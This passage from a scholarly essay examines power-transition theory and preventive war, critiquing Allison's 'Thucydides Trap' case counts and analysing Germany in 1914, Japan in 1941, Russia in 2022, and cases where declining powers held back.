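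Including the omitted cases would raise the rate of war in some instances and lower it in others. Levy thinks the shift from Spanish to French dominance during the Thirty Years' War was a genuine transition, and those two countries fought. China's economy, however, overtook Russia's in the 1990s and Japan's in 2010 without a war. A researcher who searches general histories for great rivalries will also more easily find the ones that ended in fighting, because those histories are largely about wars and what led to them. Allison's answer to complaints about missing cases is the second phase, which is meant to add regional contests and lesser powers.

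Most of Allison's cases come from European history. David Kang and Xinru Ma object to this in *Power Transitions: Thucydides Didn't Live in East Asia* (2018), and they later extended the argument to some 1,500 years of East Asian history. They find that nearly every regime change among East Asian powers before the twentieth century began with an internal challenge, and that the region was stable for long periods even though China was far stronger than its neighbours. The Ming dynasty, for example, lost Beijing to a Chinese rebel army in 1644, before the Manchus arrived to found the next dynasty.

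Allison's team acknowledges that most of its cases are European, and says that it follows historians' usual dating of the modern state system. This explains the choice of cases but does not make the results apply to Asia. Only two of the sixteen rivalries took place mainly there, and in both the rising power was Japan. Kang and Ma's evidence is also limited, because if China seldom had a rival close to its own strength, East Asian history contains few tests of what happens when one great power catches up with another. That history is better evidence that states of very unequal power can coexist peacefully, which Organski also believed.

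### Who was rising and who was ruling

Graduate students and faculty at New York University who repeated Allison's study complain that it never defines "rising power" and "ruling power" in measurable terms. The Harvard researchers concede that no agreed measure of national power exists, and promised to collect figures later. They also argue that perceptions matter, since Thucydides wrote of Sparta's fear as well as Athens' growth.

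The Hapsburgs show how much depends on which power is labelled rising and which ruling. In the 1520s they are the rising power against France and the ruling power against the Ottomans. One of the NYU case histories, on a page headed *I. Spain v. Portugal*, concludes that Spain under Charles V was both ruling and rising, depending on how one looks at it. In the Anglo-Dutch case, the ruling power was not displaced, since it kept its supremacy at sea through three wars. The Crimean War showed that Russia had been much weaker than Britain and France supposed.

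The last example would not trouble Allison, because frightened leaders act on what they believe. But if perceptions determine which cases count, the list should also include rivalries in which equally frightened leaders kept the peace.

The political scientist Steve Chan makes the most thorough case against Allison in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), which DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) review in *H-Diplo*. Chan recognises only one clear power transition in history, America's peaceful overtaking of Britain. By this standard, Allison's rate of war would be zero out of one. Levy, one of the reviewers, finds the standard too strict and would add at least the Anglo-Dutch and Franco-Spanish cases. Longtime specialists therefore disagree about whether there have been sixteen transitions, one, or some number in between.

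### Wars with other causes and other belligerents

Religion, inheritance and trade all contributed to the wars on the list. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden raised money for the invasion of Germany as the champion of Protestantism, and France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over a German candidate for the Spanish throne. In an appendix to *Destined for War*, Allison replies that the cases are more complicated than any summary and that he does not claim a single cause. This reply is partly persuasive, because a shift in power can make a quarrel over a throne far more dangerous. But a count of twelve wars does not show that it did, which would require arguing that the same quarrel would have ended peacefully between powers whose strength was not changing.

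The NYU group tried to address the problem by removing dynastic and religious rivalries, which it considered irrelevant to the United States and China. It cut three of the 21 cases on its list: the Hapsburgs against France, England against both France and the Hapsburgs, and Britain against France. The group reports that 12 of the remaining 18 cases, or 66.7 percent, led to war. A similar cut to Harvard's list left 14 cases, of which 10, or 71.4 percent, led to war.

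The replication lowered the rate only slightly. One more war among the 18 cases would have closed the gap with the trimmed Harvard list. The exclusions are also uneven, because the Swedish and Ottoman wars stayed on Harvard's list although religion mattered in both. The replication is not very independent either, because it drew on several of the same general histories. But it shows that a second team can follow the same procedure and end up with five more cases than the first.

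Each list has two cases since the Second World War, and none led to war between the rival powers. NYU attributes this to nuclear deterrence, trade and the other restraints of the present international order. That may be right, but two cases are very few. Even if the risk of war were still 75 percent, two such rivalries would both end peacefully one time in sixteen.

The wars Allison presents as contests between two states were also often fought between alliances. Britain entered the war against Louis XIV in 1689, after a Dutch prince had taken its throne, as part of a coalition that included the Holy Roman Emperor. Levy objects most to the treatment of 1914 as an Anglo-German struggle, because Germany's leaders mainly feared Russia and the naval race with Britain had largely ended by 1912. Allison partly concedes the point in the Case File, which describes a second Thucydides Trap between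 Germany and Russia. But Levy thinks the pages on Russia in Allison's book look like a late addition, ignored in the rest of the chapter. The choice of pair matters because it determines whether Germany counts as rising or declining, as it does in Lee's data.

### The missing comparison

Even if every case is correctly chosen and coded, a war rate of 75 percent means little without the rate among great powers whose relative strength was not shifting. Chan lists many great-power wars that took place without any transition, and concludes that transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Levy agrees but adds that a factor can be neither and still make war much more likely. Smoking, for example, greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, although many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

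The length of the rivalries makes a comparison group even more necessary. Allison's list dates the Ottoman–Hapsburg wars from 1526 to 1699 and the Anglo-French wars from 1689 to 1763. If two neighbouring great powers had a 2 percent chance of war each year, regardless of which was growing, they would have a 76 percent chance of at least one war in seventy years. Allison's figure could therefore arise even if shifts in power had no effect. By the project's own count, only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria, so there are plenty of other wars for a comparison group.

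Allison responds to statistical objections by agreeing that the cases are too few to derive laws from and saying that his purpose was to explore a phenomenon. This is reasonable for a historical essay, but *Destined for War* concludes that such rivalries usually lead to a violent clash, which is a claim about frequency. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania finds it frustrating that Allison makes sweeping recommendations while granting that the evidence cannot justify them.

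### How often the ruling power struck first

Levy says that both supporters and critics of power transition theory have paid far too little attention to who starts the wars. The Case File's narratives allow a rough count for Allison's twelve wars. The count includes a war if the ruling power attacked or declared war first and fear of the other side's growth was a main reason.

Two wars meet this test fairly well, and France began both. In 1521 Francis I encouraged allies to invade Hapsburg lands, two years after Charles of Spain won the imperial crown that Francis also wanted. Francis had said beforehand that Charles's election could do him immeasurable harm, and Dale Copeland regards the attack as a deliberate preventive war. In 1870 Napoleon III declared war on Prussia, whose population had risen from a third of France's in 1820 to almost four-fifths. The Belfer Center says that France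 felt it had to fight before Prussia grew stronger. Even this case fits imperfectly, since Bismarck wanted the war and provoked it. Both attacks failed badly, and the enemy captured both French rulers.

Three more wars are doubtful:

- **Britain in 1803.** France had declared war on Britain in 1793, but Britain ended the short peace of 1802–03, alarmed at how Napoleon was using it to extend French power. Whether this counts depends on whether one sees a new war or the second half of an old one.
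- **Britain and France in 1854.** They declared war on Russia out of fear that it would dominate a collapsing Ottoman Empire. Russia had already occupied Ottoman territory, so they were also coming to the aid of a state under attack. But they landed in the Crimea after the Russians had withdrawn from that territory, and their target was the naval base at Sevastopol, which suggests that they wanted to reduce Russia's future strength.
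- **Germany in 1914.** This qualifies only if the pair is Germany and Russia, with Germany as the established power. In Allison's main coding Germany is the rising power and the case does not count.

The war of 1939 fits the test less well than that of 1854, although in both cases Britain and France declared war after a rising power had attacked another country. By 1939 they had let Germany rearm for six years, and they went to war over an invasion they had publicly promised to resist. France also moved first in 1688, but if Louis XIV feared any power's growth, it was not Britain's but that of the Hapsburg emperor, who was then winning a war against the Turks.

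The ruling power therefore struck first out of fear of decline in between two and five of the twelve wars, or 13 to 31 percent of all sixteen rivalries. Rising powers moved first more often, in seven of the twelve wars on Allison's coding, or six if Germany counts as the declining side in 1914. Patrick Rhamey, another of Chan's reviewers, likewise reads Lemke's statistical study as evidence that challengers are more likely than dominant powers to start a war.

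Sometimes the rising power is the one that expects to decline. Japan is the rising power in both of its cases, yet Levy sees fear of decline behind its attacks on Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley have built a theory around such powers, whose rise has peaked. If Japan's two cases count, a party that expected to weaken struck first in as many as seven of the twelve wars. Gustavus Adolphus might be an eighth example. He told Swedish nobles in 1627 that the Catholic powers were advancing on them like waves, but he was seeking support for an invasion and may have exaggerated his fears.

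### How far the 75 percent can move

In four of the twelve wars, the listed rivalry was arguably not the main cause. Sweden joined a German war that had begun twelve years earlier. In 1688 Louis XIV attacked the Rhineland, not Britain. The wars of the French Revolution began in 1792 between France and Austria, and the Crimean War began between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. Excluding these four would lower the total from 12 wars in 16 rivalries to 8 in 16, or 50 percent.

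Another researcher could just as easily raise the figure by removing three of the peaceful cases. Spain and Portugal made their treaty before 1500. The Soviet economy never came close to overtaking the American one. Reunified Germany gained influence within the European Union but had no nuclear weapons and did not threaten to displace Britain or France by force. Without these three cases, the rate of war is 12 in 13, or 92 percent. A third researcher might accept all sixteen, restore the Soviet–Japanese case that Allison dropped, and add China's peaceful overtaking of Russia and Japan, for a rate of 12 in 19, or 63 percent.

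None of these choices is absurd, and each changes only three or four cases. Even with Allison's own coding, the 95 percent confidence interval for a war rate of 12 in 16 runs from about 48 to 93 percent. The cases also overlap, as they do in *The War Ledger*. Germany is on one side of four of them, and the two world wars account for three.

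## Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and Russia in 2022

Counts of wars can show which side attacked first, but explaining why requires evidence of what a few people in its government believed. Historians know a good deal about the German decisions of July 1914 and the Japanese decisions of 1941. The wars that followed are among those scholars most often describe as attacks by states that expected to weaken. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the most disputed recent candidate for that description.

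### Copeland's theory of major war

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) gives the fullest theory of why declining states begin the largest wars. Like Organski, Copeland looks at changes in relative power, but he expects the declining state to attack rather than the rising one. Like Lee, he thinks a rising state does better to wait, even if it wants status rather than security. The most likely attacker is therefore the state with the strongest military, once its leaders expect to lose that lead. Copeland assumes that these leaders want only security and can't know what the rising state will want later.

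The number of great powers affects how strong the declining state must be before it attacks. When there are several, it may have to fight most of the others, so it will attack only if it is well ahead of each of them. When there are only two, it has one serious opponent and can attack when it is about as strong, or sometimes weaker. Copeland's examples of war between two roughly equal powers are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Hapsburgs.

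War also becomes more likely when decline looks deep and inevitable. To explain when decline looks this way, Copeland separates military power from economic power and from "potential" power, the people and resources that a state could later turn into economic strength. A state with a large economy and a neglected army can recover by spending more on its military, but a state that leads in military power and trails in the other two cannot, because its rival can eventually outbuild it.

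Copeland tests the theory on both world wars, the beginning of the Cold War, the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, and the major wars from ancient Greece to Napoleon. He concludes that German leaders went to war in both world wars only after they saw that Germany was declining. The declining great power also brought on the seven other major wars, all before 1900. The state that foresaw its own decline also started each of the main crises of the early Cold War.

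Nine wars out of nine is a striking result but, like Taylor's claim about the wars of 1848 to 1918, it is weak evidence of how often decline leads to war. The Cold War cases help a little, since none of them ended in a major war, but Copeland still chose them because there was a crisis. The result also depends on which states count as declining. Copeland classifies Germany in 1939 as declining, while Lee's data classify it as rising.

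### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

In 1914 Germany's leaders were worried about decline relative to Russia, not Britain, which Germany had already overtaken in industry. Russia had about two and a half times Germany's population and was industrialising fast. In the summer of 1914 it adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by roughly 40 percent by 1917, and it was using French loans to build railways towards the German border.

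The railways alarmed Germany because its strategy relied on Russia mobilising slowly. Under what historians usually call the Schlieffen Plan, most of the German army would defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east. France had also lengthened its military service from two years to three. Germany's expected decline was relative to the Franco-Russian alliance. Levy notes that German generals were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to beat Russia and France together.

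There is good evidence that German leaders expected Russia to overtake Germany. Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the foreign office, later said that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. By Jagow's account, Moltke urged him to bring about a war before then, and he refused. But on 18 July Jagow wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. Earlier that month the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said that the future belonged to Russia, according to a record made by his aide Kurt Riezler.

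On 28 June a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne. On 5 and 6 July the Kaiser and Bethmann promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia ordered general mobilisation two days later. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. Hal Brands noted in The American Interest (2018) that Moltke foresaw a war that would wreck European civilisation for decades, yet pressed on anyway. In 1918 Bethmann told a liberal politician that the war had been, in a sense, preventive, because the soldiers had said that Germany could still fight without being defeated but would not be able to in two years.

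Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Jagow and Bethmann gave those two accounts after the war had begun, when fear was a more respectable motive than ambition. Historians have also questioned whether Riezler later rewrote his diary entries for July 1914. Jagow's letter of 18 July is better evidence because it dates from the crisis itself, though in it he was trying to persuade an ambassador who disagreed with the policy.

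It is also doubtful that Bethmann wanted a general war. He seems to have preferred a quick Austrian victory over Serbia while Russia stayed out. When the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory reply on 28 July, he thought every reason for war had gone, and early on 30 July Bethmann urged Vienna to accept mediation. Scholars who believe he wanted a general war regard this appeal as an attempt to put the blame on Russia, which fits Levy's point that German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. If Bethmann hoped to keep the war small, fear of decline explains why he accepted such a large risk, though he did not set out to destroy Russian power.

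Austria-Hungary chose to attack Serbia for its own reasons. Its leaders feared that Serbia would attract the empire's South Slavs and break the empire apart. Any account that begins with the German general staff leaves out this decision.

### Why war came in 1914 and not in an earlier crisis

If Germany was afraid of Russian power, 1905 was a much better time to attack. Japan had just beaten Russia, revolution had broken out in Russian cities, and France would have had little help. Germany confronted France diplomatically over Morocco that year but did not use the dispute to start a war. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Moltke called for war, the sooner the better, but again no war followed.

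Levy and the historian William Mulligan compare the July crisis with the crises that preceded it in *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021). A cause that had been present for years cannot by itself explain why war broke out in the summer of 1914, so the comparison focuses on what had changed.

Austria and Russia came close to fighting over the Balkans in the winter of 1912–13, but much had changed by July 1914. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in two Balkan wars, which made it look far more dangerous to Vienna. Germany had held Austria back during those wars but now encouraged it to act. The assassination of Franz Ferdinand gave Austria a grievance that other governments could understand, and it removed the most influential opponent of a war with Serbia. Russia's new army programme also made 1917 look like a deadline.

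Russia had also become less willing to back down. Levy complains that studies of preventive war usually neglect the rising state, which might be expected to appease its rival to buy time. Russian leaders had done roughly that when they gave way over Bosnia in 1909 and when they pressed Serbia in 1912–13 to give up its claim to a port on the Adriatic. In July 1914 they knew that they would be stronger in 1917, but they decided that another retreat would ruin their position in the Balkans and invite further demands. If Russia had backed down again, Austria might have fought only a small war, and Germany might have had no occasion for a larger one.

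Germany might have backed Austria even without the fear of 1917, because Austria was its only dependable ally, but it would have had much less reason to risk fighting three great powers. The expectation of decline was therefore probably necessary for the general war of 1914, but 1905 and 1912 are evidence that it was far from enough. This war fits Copeland's theory best of the three. Germany had the strongest army among several great powers, it was behind Russia in potential power, and its leaders saw no way to catch up.

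### Japan's oil and America's shipyards

In 1941 the United States had an economy about five times the size of Japan's. Japan had been expanding since it seized Manchuria in 1931 and had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. Whether it counts as a rising or a declining power depends on the dates chosen. Over the previous ten years it was rising, and Allison, like Monteiro and Debs, treats it as a rising power. Over the three years its leaders were looking ahead to, it was losing ground quickly to the United States.

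One cause was American rearmament. The Two-Ocean Navy Act of 1940 authorised so many new ships that Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, knew the United States well. Brands relates that he warned that nobody who had seen Detroit's car factories and Texas's oil fields could think Japan capable of a naval race with the United States.

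Oil made the matter urgent. Japan bought around four-fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japanese assets, and the freeze soon became a complete oil embargo. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, or less if it fought. In October Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told a conference that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. The nearest alternative supply was in the Dutch East Indies, but the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and American bases in the Philippines could threaten the route there.

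Copeland, as summarised beside Levy's essay, traces Japan's problem to the Depression, when other countries restricted trade and Japanese leaders began to doubt that they could buy the resources they needed. He sees Japan's attack as a desperate preventive war, chosen as the lesser of two evils. Levy treats Japan as the important exception to the rule that weak states rarely attack stronger ones whose lead is growing, and as a good example of taking large risks to avoid a loss. At a conference in September, Nagano compared Japan to a patient who might die in an operation but would certainly decline without one.

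Powell's model can explain why most weak states don't attack much stronger rivals and why some do. In the version that goes on forever, if war destroys 10 percent of the prize, a fall of just over 11 percentage points in a state's chance of winning causes war, whatever level it falls from. A state whose chance will drop from 30 percent to 10 percent therefore has a reason to attack now, although it will probably lose. A state whose chance is already only 10 percent does not, because its chance can't fall by more than 10 points. Most weak states facing a much stronger rival are in that second position.

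Japanese leaders thought they had some chance because they were not planning to conquer the United States. They hoped to take South-East Asia in a few months, fortify a ring of islands around it, and inflict such heavy losses that Washington would settle. They were also counting on Germany to defeat Britain or the Soviet Union. Few of them were confident. Yamamoto expected early successes but doubted that Japan could sustain them for more than about a year.

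Japan's expectation of decline is better documented than Germany's or Russia's, because minutes survive from the conferences where the army, the navy and the cabinet argued about it through the autumn of 1941. Its importance is also harder to dispute, since Japan would have had good reason not to attack the United States that year if American oil had still been arriving, at least while it was stuck in its war in China.

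Even so, Japan had partly caused its own decline. The embargo and much of the rearmament were responses to Japanese conquests, and Japan could probably have regained its oil supply by giving them up. In November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, proposed restoring trade as part of a settlement in which Japan would withdraw from China and Indochina. The Japanese cabinet took this as an ultimatum. Fear of decline led to war only because the government would not consider the one peaceful way to stop the decline, and it refused more for the sake of empire and the army's prestige than because of the balance of power.

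Japan also fits Copeland's theory less well than he suggests in his account of the attack. According to the theory, when there are several great powers, as there were in 1941, only a state with marked military superiority will start a major war, and Japan did not have that superiority.

### Did Russia fear losing Ukraine for good?

Ukraine in 2021 had less than a third of Russia's population and an economy about a ninth the size. It was not going to overtake Russia, but it might ally with much stronger states, or arm itself well enough with their help that Russia could no longer coerce it. As with Athens and Corcyra, the feared shift was a change of alignment.

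Smith (2024) applies the bargaining argument to the war in *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*. Russia was the declining party in that its bargaining position towards Ukraine was strong but likely to weaken. Smith thinks the same logic helps to explain Ukraine's decisions too. If Ukraine had promised to stay neutral and stop cooperating with Western armies, it would have been weaker the next time Russia made demands. Russia could not know that a later Ukrainian government would keep the promise. D'Anieri (2023) gives a similar explanation for the failure of the Minsk agreements, the deals of 2014 and 2015 that were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. He thinks neither side could make its promises believable, and that this was a separate obstacle from the dispute over territory.

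Smith argues that the commitment problem exposes flaws in the claim that NATO provoked Russia, though many people who say that Russia feared a shift in power also make that claim. History gives Smith's view some support. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia broke that promise in 2014, when Ukraine was officially neutral. A pledge from NATO never to admit Ukraine would have removed one Russian worry, but Ukraine would still have had no reason to trust a Russian pledge in return.

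In *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), the political scientist Barry Posen argues that Russia had a preventive motive for invading Ukraine. In his account, Ukrainian membership of NATO would have shifted the balance of power irretrievably against Russia, and American and allied training and weapons were reducing the time Russia had to prevent it without excessive losses. Avril Haines, then the American director of national intelligence, similarly said that Putin saw Ukraine's integration with the West as a threat and believed that, on current trends, military action would only become more difficult.

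Posen derives five predictions from the theory:

- The Russian foreign policy establishment, as well as Putin, should have seen Ukrainian membership as a threat.
- Russia should have tried to stop it by other means first.
- The fear should have had some basis in military fact.
- There should have been evidence that membership was a real prospect.
- The chance to act should have been disappearing.

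He finds support for all five. Russian officials had objected for years, and practical ties between NATO and Ukraine kept growing after NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member. Geoffrey Roberts reaches a similar conclusion from the public record in *'Now or Never'*. Roberts thinks Putin expected a stronger Ukraine to try to retake Crimea and the Donbas by force, and judged war in 2022 less risky than war later.

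Posen says that he takes the theory of preventive war as valid and uses it to make sense of incomplete facts. This is a legitimate way to interpret one war, but it means the article can't also serve as a test of the theory. A count of preventive wars should not include it as independent confirmation.

### Ideology and misjudgement as explanations of 2022

Goldgeier and Taylor (2025), in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War*, dispute nearly every step of this argument. They argue that Ukraine was not close to joining NATO in 2021. France and Germany had blocked the formal path to membership in 2008, later American presidents had not pursued it, and shortly before the invasion the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, told Putin that Ukraine would not join in the next thirty years. By 2014 the United States had withdrawn 80 percent of its troops and all of its roughly 6,000 main battle tanks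 from Europe. Much of the military cooperation that Posen points to came after Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014.

In their view, Putin went to war mainly because he had long believed that Ukraine belongs under Russian control. He chose war after everything else he had tried had failed, and a poor decision-making process led him to believe that overthrowing the government in Kyiv would be easy. *Plan Z* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion. It identifies four questions on which a Russia seeking security should have behaved differently from one with another aim, and on each it finds the evidence hard to reconcile with a Russia that mainly sought security.

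Supporters of the security explanation have replied. Defense Priorities, in *Assessing realist and liberal explanations for the Russo-Ukrainian war*, argues that neither a constant imperial ambition nor a fear of democracy next door fits much of the available evidence on Putin's behaviour. Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen (2026) continued the argument in *Correspondence*, an exchange in *International Security*.

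The two sides partly agree. Goldgeier and Taylor allow that Putin may have believed, against the evidence, that Ukraine was about to join NATO, but say the threat was to his ability to control Ukraine. A leader who attacks because he will soon be unable to control a neighbour is acting on a "better now than later" calculation, even if he has no right to control it and is in no danger himself. Fearon's and Powell's models do not explain why the declining party wants the thing in dispute. Putin could therefore have valued Ukraine so highly because he believed in empire, and still have attacked when he did because he expected to lose the ability to control it.

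They disagree about whether Putin thought he was running out of time to act. *Weakness is lethal*, an opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent, says that by late 2021 he believed he had both a need and a historic opportunity to take control of Ukraine. Those motives differ, because a leader who sees an opportunity may attack because he expects to win easily, without any thought of being weaker later. The invasion plan suggests that the opportunity mattered a great deal, since Russia sent a force far too small to occupy a country of forty million people if they resisted.

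Johnson (2024), in *The war puzzle revisited*, treats Ukraine as the clearest illustration of an old paradox, that states are fearful in peacetime and overconfident on the eve of war. Fear and overconfidence are compatible in the bargaining model, because a state that overestimates its current strength can also overestimate how much it will decline. If Putin overestimated his chance of winning in 2022 but was realistic about his chance in 2030, the fall between the two would have looked larger than it was.

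Finland, which has a land border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, applied to join NATO in May 2022 and became a member the following April. Russia threatened consequences but did not attack. If the approach of NATO's border were enough by itself to make Russia fight, Finland should have been in danger during those eleven months. The comparison with Ukraine is imperfect because most of the Russian army was busy there, and Posen could add that Ukraine's border is longer and its position more important. But Russia's restraint fits better with a special Russian claim on Ukraine than with a general fear of NATO.

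Russia in 2022 is the weakest of the three examples of a war caused by fear of decline. On the public evidence, Putin probably expected Ukraine to move further from Russia's influence, and this probably affected when he invaded. It is much less clear that he would have left Ukraine alone if he had thought time was on his side, because Russia had already used force there in 2014 and he expected an easy victory. The Russian records that might settle the question are closed.

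### Rising states that have peaked

Germany and Japan had both risen quickly before their leaders began to fear decline. In 2018, Brands argued more generally that a dissatisfied state is most dangerous when it has been rising, its leaders have promised their people greatness, and it peaks before they have delivered it. Those leaders may gamble because they think they will not get another chance. Brands compares this to the theory that people revolt when raised expectations are disappointed, rather than when they are most oppressed. He and Michael Beckley developed the idea in *Danger Zone* (2022), a book about China.

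Copeland assumes that a declining state only wants to be safe, while Brands assumes that it wants to change the existing order and fears missing the chance. Japan fits Brands's description well, because its leaders were trying to complete an empire and could have been safe if they had stopped. Germany in 1914 is a mixed case, because its leaders feared a war on two fronts but also wanted world power.

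Germany had arguably not "peaked", since its economy was still growing and it was still pulling ahead of Britain. Its prospects looked bad only in comparison with Russia's, chiefly in the number of soldiers and the speed of trains. Japan's rise was checked from outside, when the United States cut off its oil. In both cases leaders feared what a particular rival would soon be able to do, which their own country's growth figures would not have shown.

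Russia is the best test, because Brands wrote about it before the full invasion of Ukraine. In 2018 he pointed out that the Russian economy had shrunk between 2014 and 2017 while the American one grew by more than a trillion dollars, and that Russian defence spending had fallen by perhaps 20 percent in a year. He warned that Putin might develop a "now-or-never" mentality and take greater risks, while Chinese leaders still seemed to think that time was on their side. Putin took an enormous risk four years later by invading Ukraine, which counts in favour of the theory. However, Brands did not include a full invasion of Ukraine in his list of possible dangers, which ran from cyberattacks and election interference to a crisis in the Baltic and the limited use of nuclear weapons. The list was also so broad that almost any aggressive Russian act would have seemed to confirm his warning.

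It is also unclear which decline Putin was responding to. In the debate about NATO, both sides argue about Ukraine's drift towards the West, which would have worried Putin even if the Russian economy had been booming. Neither side gives slow economic growth as the main reason for the invasion, and high energy prices had improved Russia's finances by late 2021.

Brands chose Germany and Japan knowing that both had gone to war, but some states that peaked have stayed at peace. For thirty years Japan's economy seemed likely to overtake America's. It stopped catching up in the 1990s, and the Japanese government never considered going to war over this.

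## Rising rivals that were left alone

Lists of wars omit peaceful cases such as Japan in the 1990s, but anyone estimating how often declining parties strike first needs to include them. The most useful are those in which leaders saw an unfavourable shift coming and had some means of stopping it by force. Historians know four of these well: Britain's response to the rise of the United States around 1900, the British and French response to German rearmament in the 1930s, and the American responses to the Soviet bomb and to the Chinese bomb.

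### Britain and the United States, 1895–1903

The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s and was about two-thirds larger by 1900. Britain still had by far the stronger navy in 1895, with dozens of modern battleships to the United States' handful, but Congress had begun to pay for more. British governments could see that they would be unable to outbuild the Americans, the French and the Russians all at once.

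In 1895 President Cleveland demanded arbitration of the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and in December he told Congress that the United States should determine the line itself and defend it. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, wanted to hold out. In January 1896 he warned his finance minister that a war with America before long had become more than a possibility, and that the naval budget should allow for it. He had no plan to start that war, and his cabinet chose arbitration. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal share in any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British judge on the Alaskan border tribunal voted with the Americans against Canada.

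There is no sign that the British cabinet considered attacking the United States to stop its growth. Salisbury thought about it only in hindsight, writing to a colleague in 1902 that Britain could have cut American power to a manageable size by intervening in the Civil War, and that a nation does not get two such chances. By the 1890s the Royal Navy could have closed American ports, but it could not have undone America's lead in population and industry, and the United States could have invaded Canada. Britain also had more dangerous rivals closer to home, and American aims were mostly in the Western Hemisphere, where Britain could make concessions without serious harm.

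Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) calls the shift from Britain to the United States the only peaceful change of leading power in history, and Allison counts it among his four peaceful rivalries. It is weaker evidence of restraint than it sounds, because by the time British leaders began to worry, a war could no longer have solved their problem, so they had little reason to start one. Britain had a better opportunity to check the United States in 1862, during the Civil War. The cabinet discussed offering to mediate, which would have helped the South, but decided against it.

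### Germany before it was ready, 1933–36

Britain and France had a much better military opportunity in the 1930s. When Hitler took power in 1933, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having an air force. Two years later he announced conscription and revealed that he was building an air force, so the military balance was clearly shifting toward Germany. Historians disagree about whether Poland's leader, Józef Piłsudski, sounded out France about a preventive war as early as 1933.

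On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent about 20,000 soldiers into the Rhineland, the region bordering France that Germany had promised to keep free of troops. When French ministers discussed a military response, General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the army, told them that France would have to mobilise and that the Germans had nearly 300,000 men there, a figure he reached by including police and paramilitaries. The caretaker government was weeks from an election and would not act without Britain. The British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told his cabinet that France might smash Germany with Russian help, but that the result would probably be a communist Germany.

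Baldwin's remark fits an explanation by the political scientist Scott Silverstone, which Levy summarises. Silverstone argues that British and French leaders feared that even a successful war would lack legitimacy at home and leave an unstable order that many people regarded as unjust. France had already occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, in 1923 to collect reparations, which led to a general strike there and a quarrel with Britain. If Britain and France had defeated Germany in 1936, they would have had to control a hostile country of 67 million people for years or watch it rearm again. The simple bargaining model omits this problem because it assumes that one war settles everything.

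Norrin Ripsman and Levy (2007) put more weight on British expectations. According to Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, they argue that British officials used appeasement to buy time because they thought the balance would move in Britain's favour by the late 1930s, once its rearmament took effect. If this is right, Britain did not see itself as a declining party, or at least did not expect to be one for long, so the case offers little evidence about what leaders do when they expect no recovery. France had less reason for such confidence because it had a smaller population and fewer young men reaching military age. Its dependence on Britain better explains why it held back.

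Public opinion would have been an obstacle in any case, since voters who would not pay for rearmament were unlikely to support an invasion. Baldwin later told the House of Commons that nothing would have made losing the election more certain than campaigning for rearmament.

British and French rearmament eventually put Hitler under time pressure too. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its lead would shrink as other countries rearmed. Copeland classifies Germany in 1939 as a declining power because of this kind of reasoning.

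### The American monopoly on the bomb

The Soviet bomb was the kind of threat that should produce a preventive attack, because it met nearly every condition on Levy's list. The expected shift in power was large and permanent, and it would give a hostile rival nuclear weapons. With only two great powers, the United States could not hope that a third state would contain the Soviet Union.

American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949, ending the American nuclear monopoly about four years earlier than most officials had expected. Brands writes in *The American Interest* that several American strategists, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, advocated a preventive war before Moscow had usable weapons. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, says the United States considered the idea in 1949–54, which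 was mostly after the first Soviet test.

Support for preventive war against the Soviet Union was strongest in the air force. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the remark. Days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week. Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

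The United States held back partly because it could not be sure of winning quickly. It had only about fifty atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that even destroying seventy Soviet cities with them would not win the war, and the Soviet army might meanwhile overrun Western Europe. The American stockpile had reached nearly 300 by June 1950, but the Soviets could have had a few bombs by then.

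From February to April 1950, a team led by the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote *NSC-68*, a secret review of American strategy. It warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have 200 atomic bombs, enough for a devastating surprise attack. It nonetheless rejected a first strike because one would be morally repugnant to Americans and was unlikely to be decisive. Instead, it recommended a huge military build-up. After the Korean War began in June, American defence spending roughly tripled.

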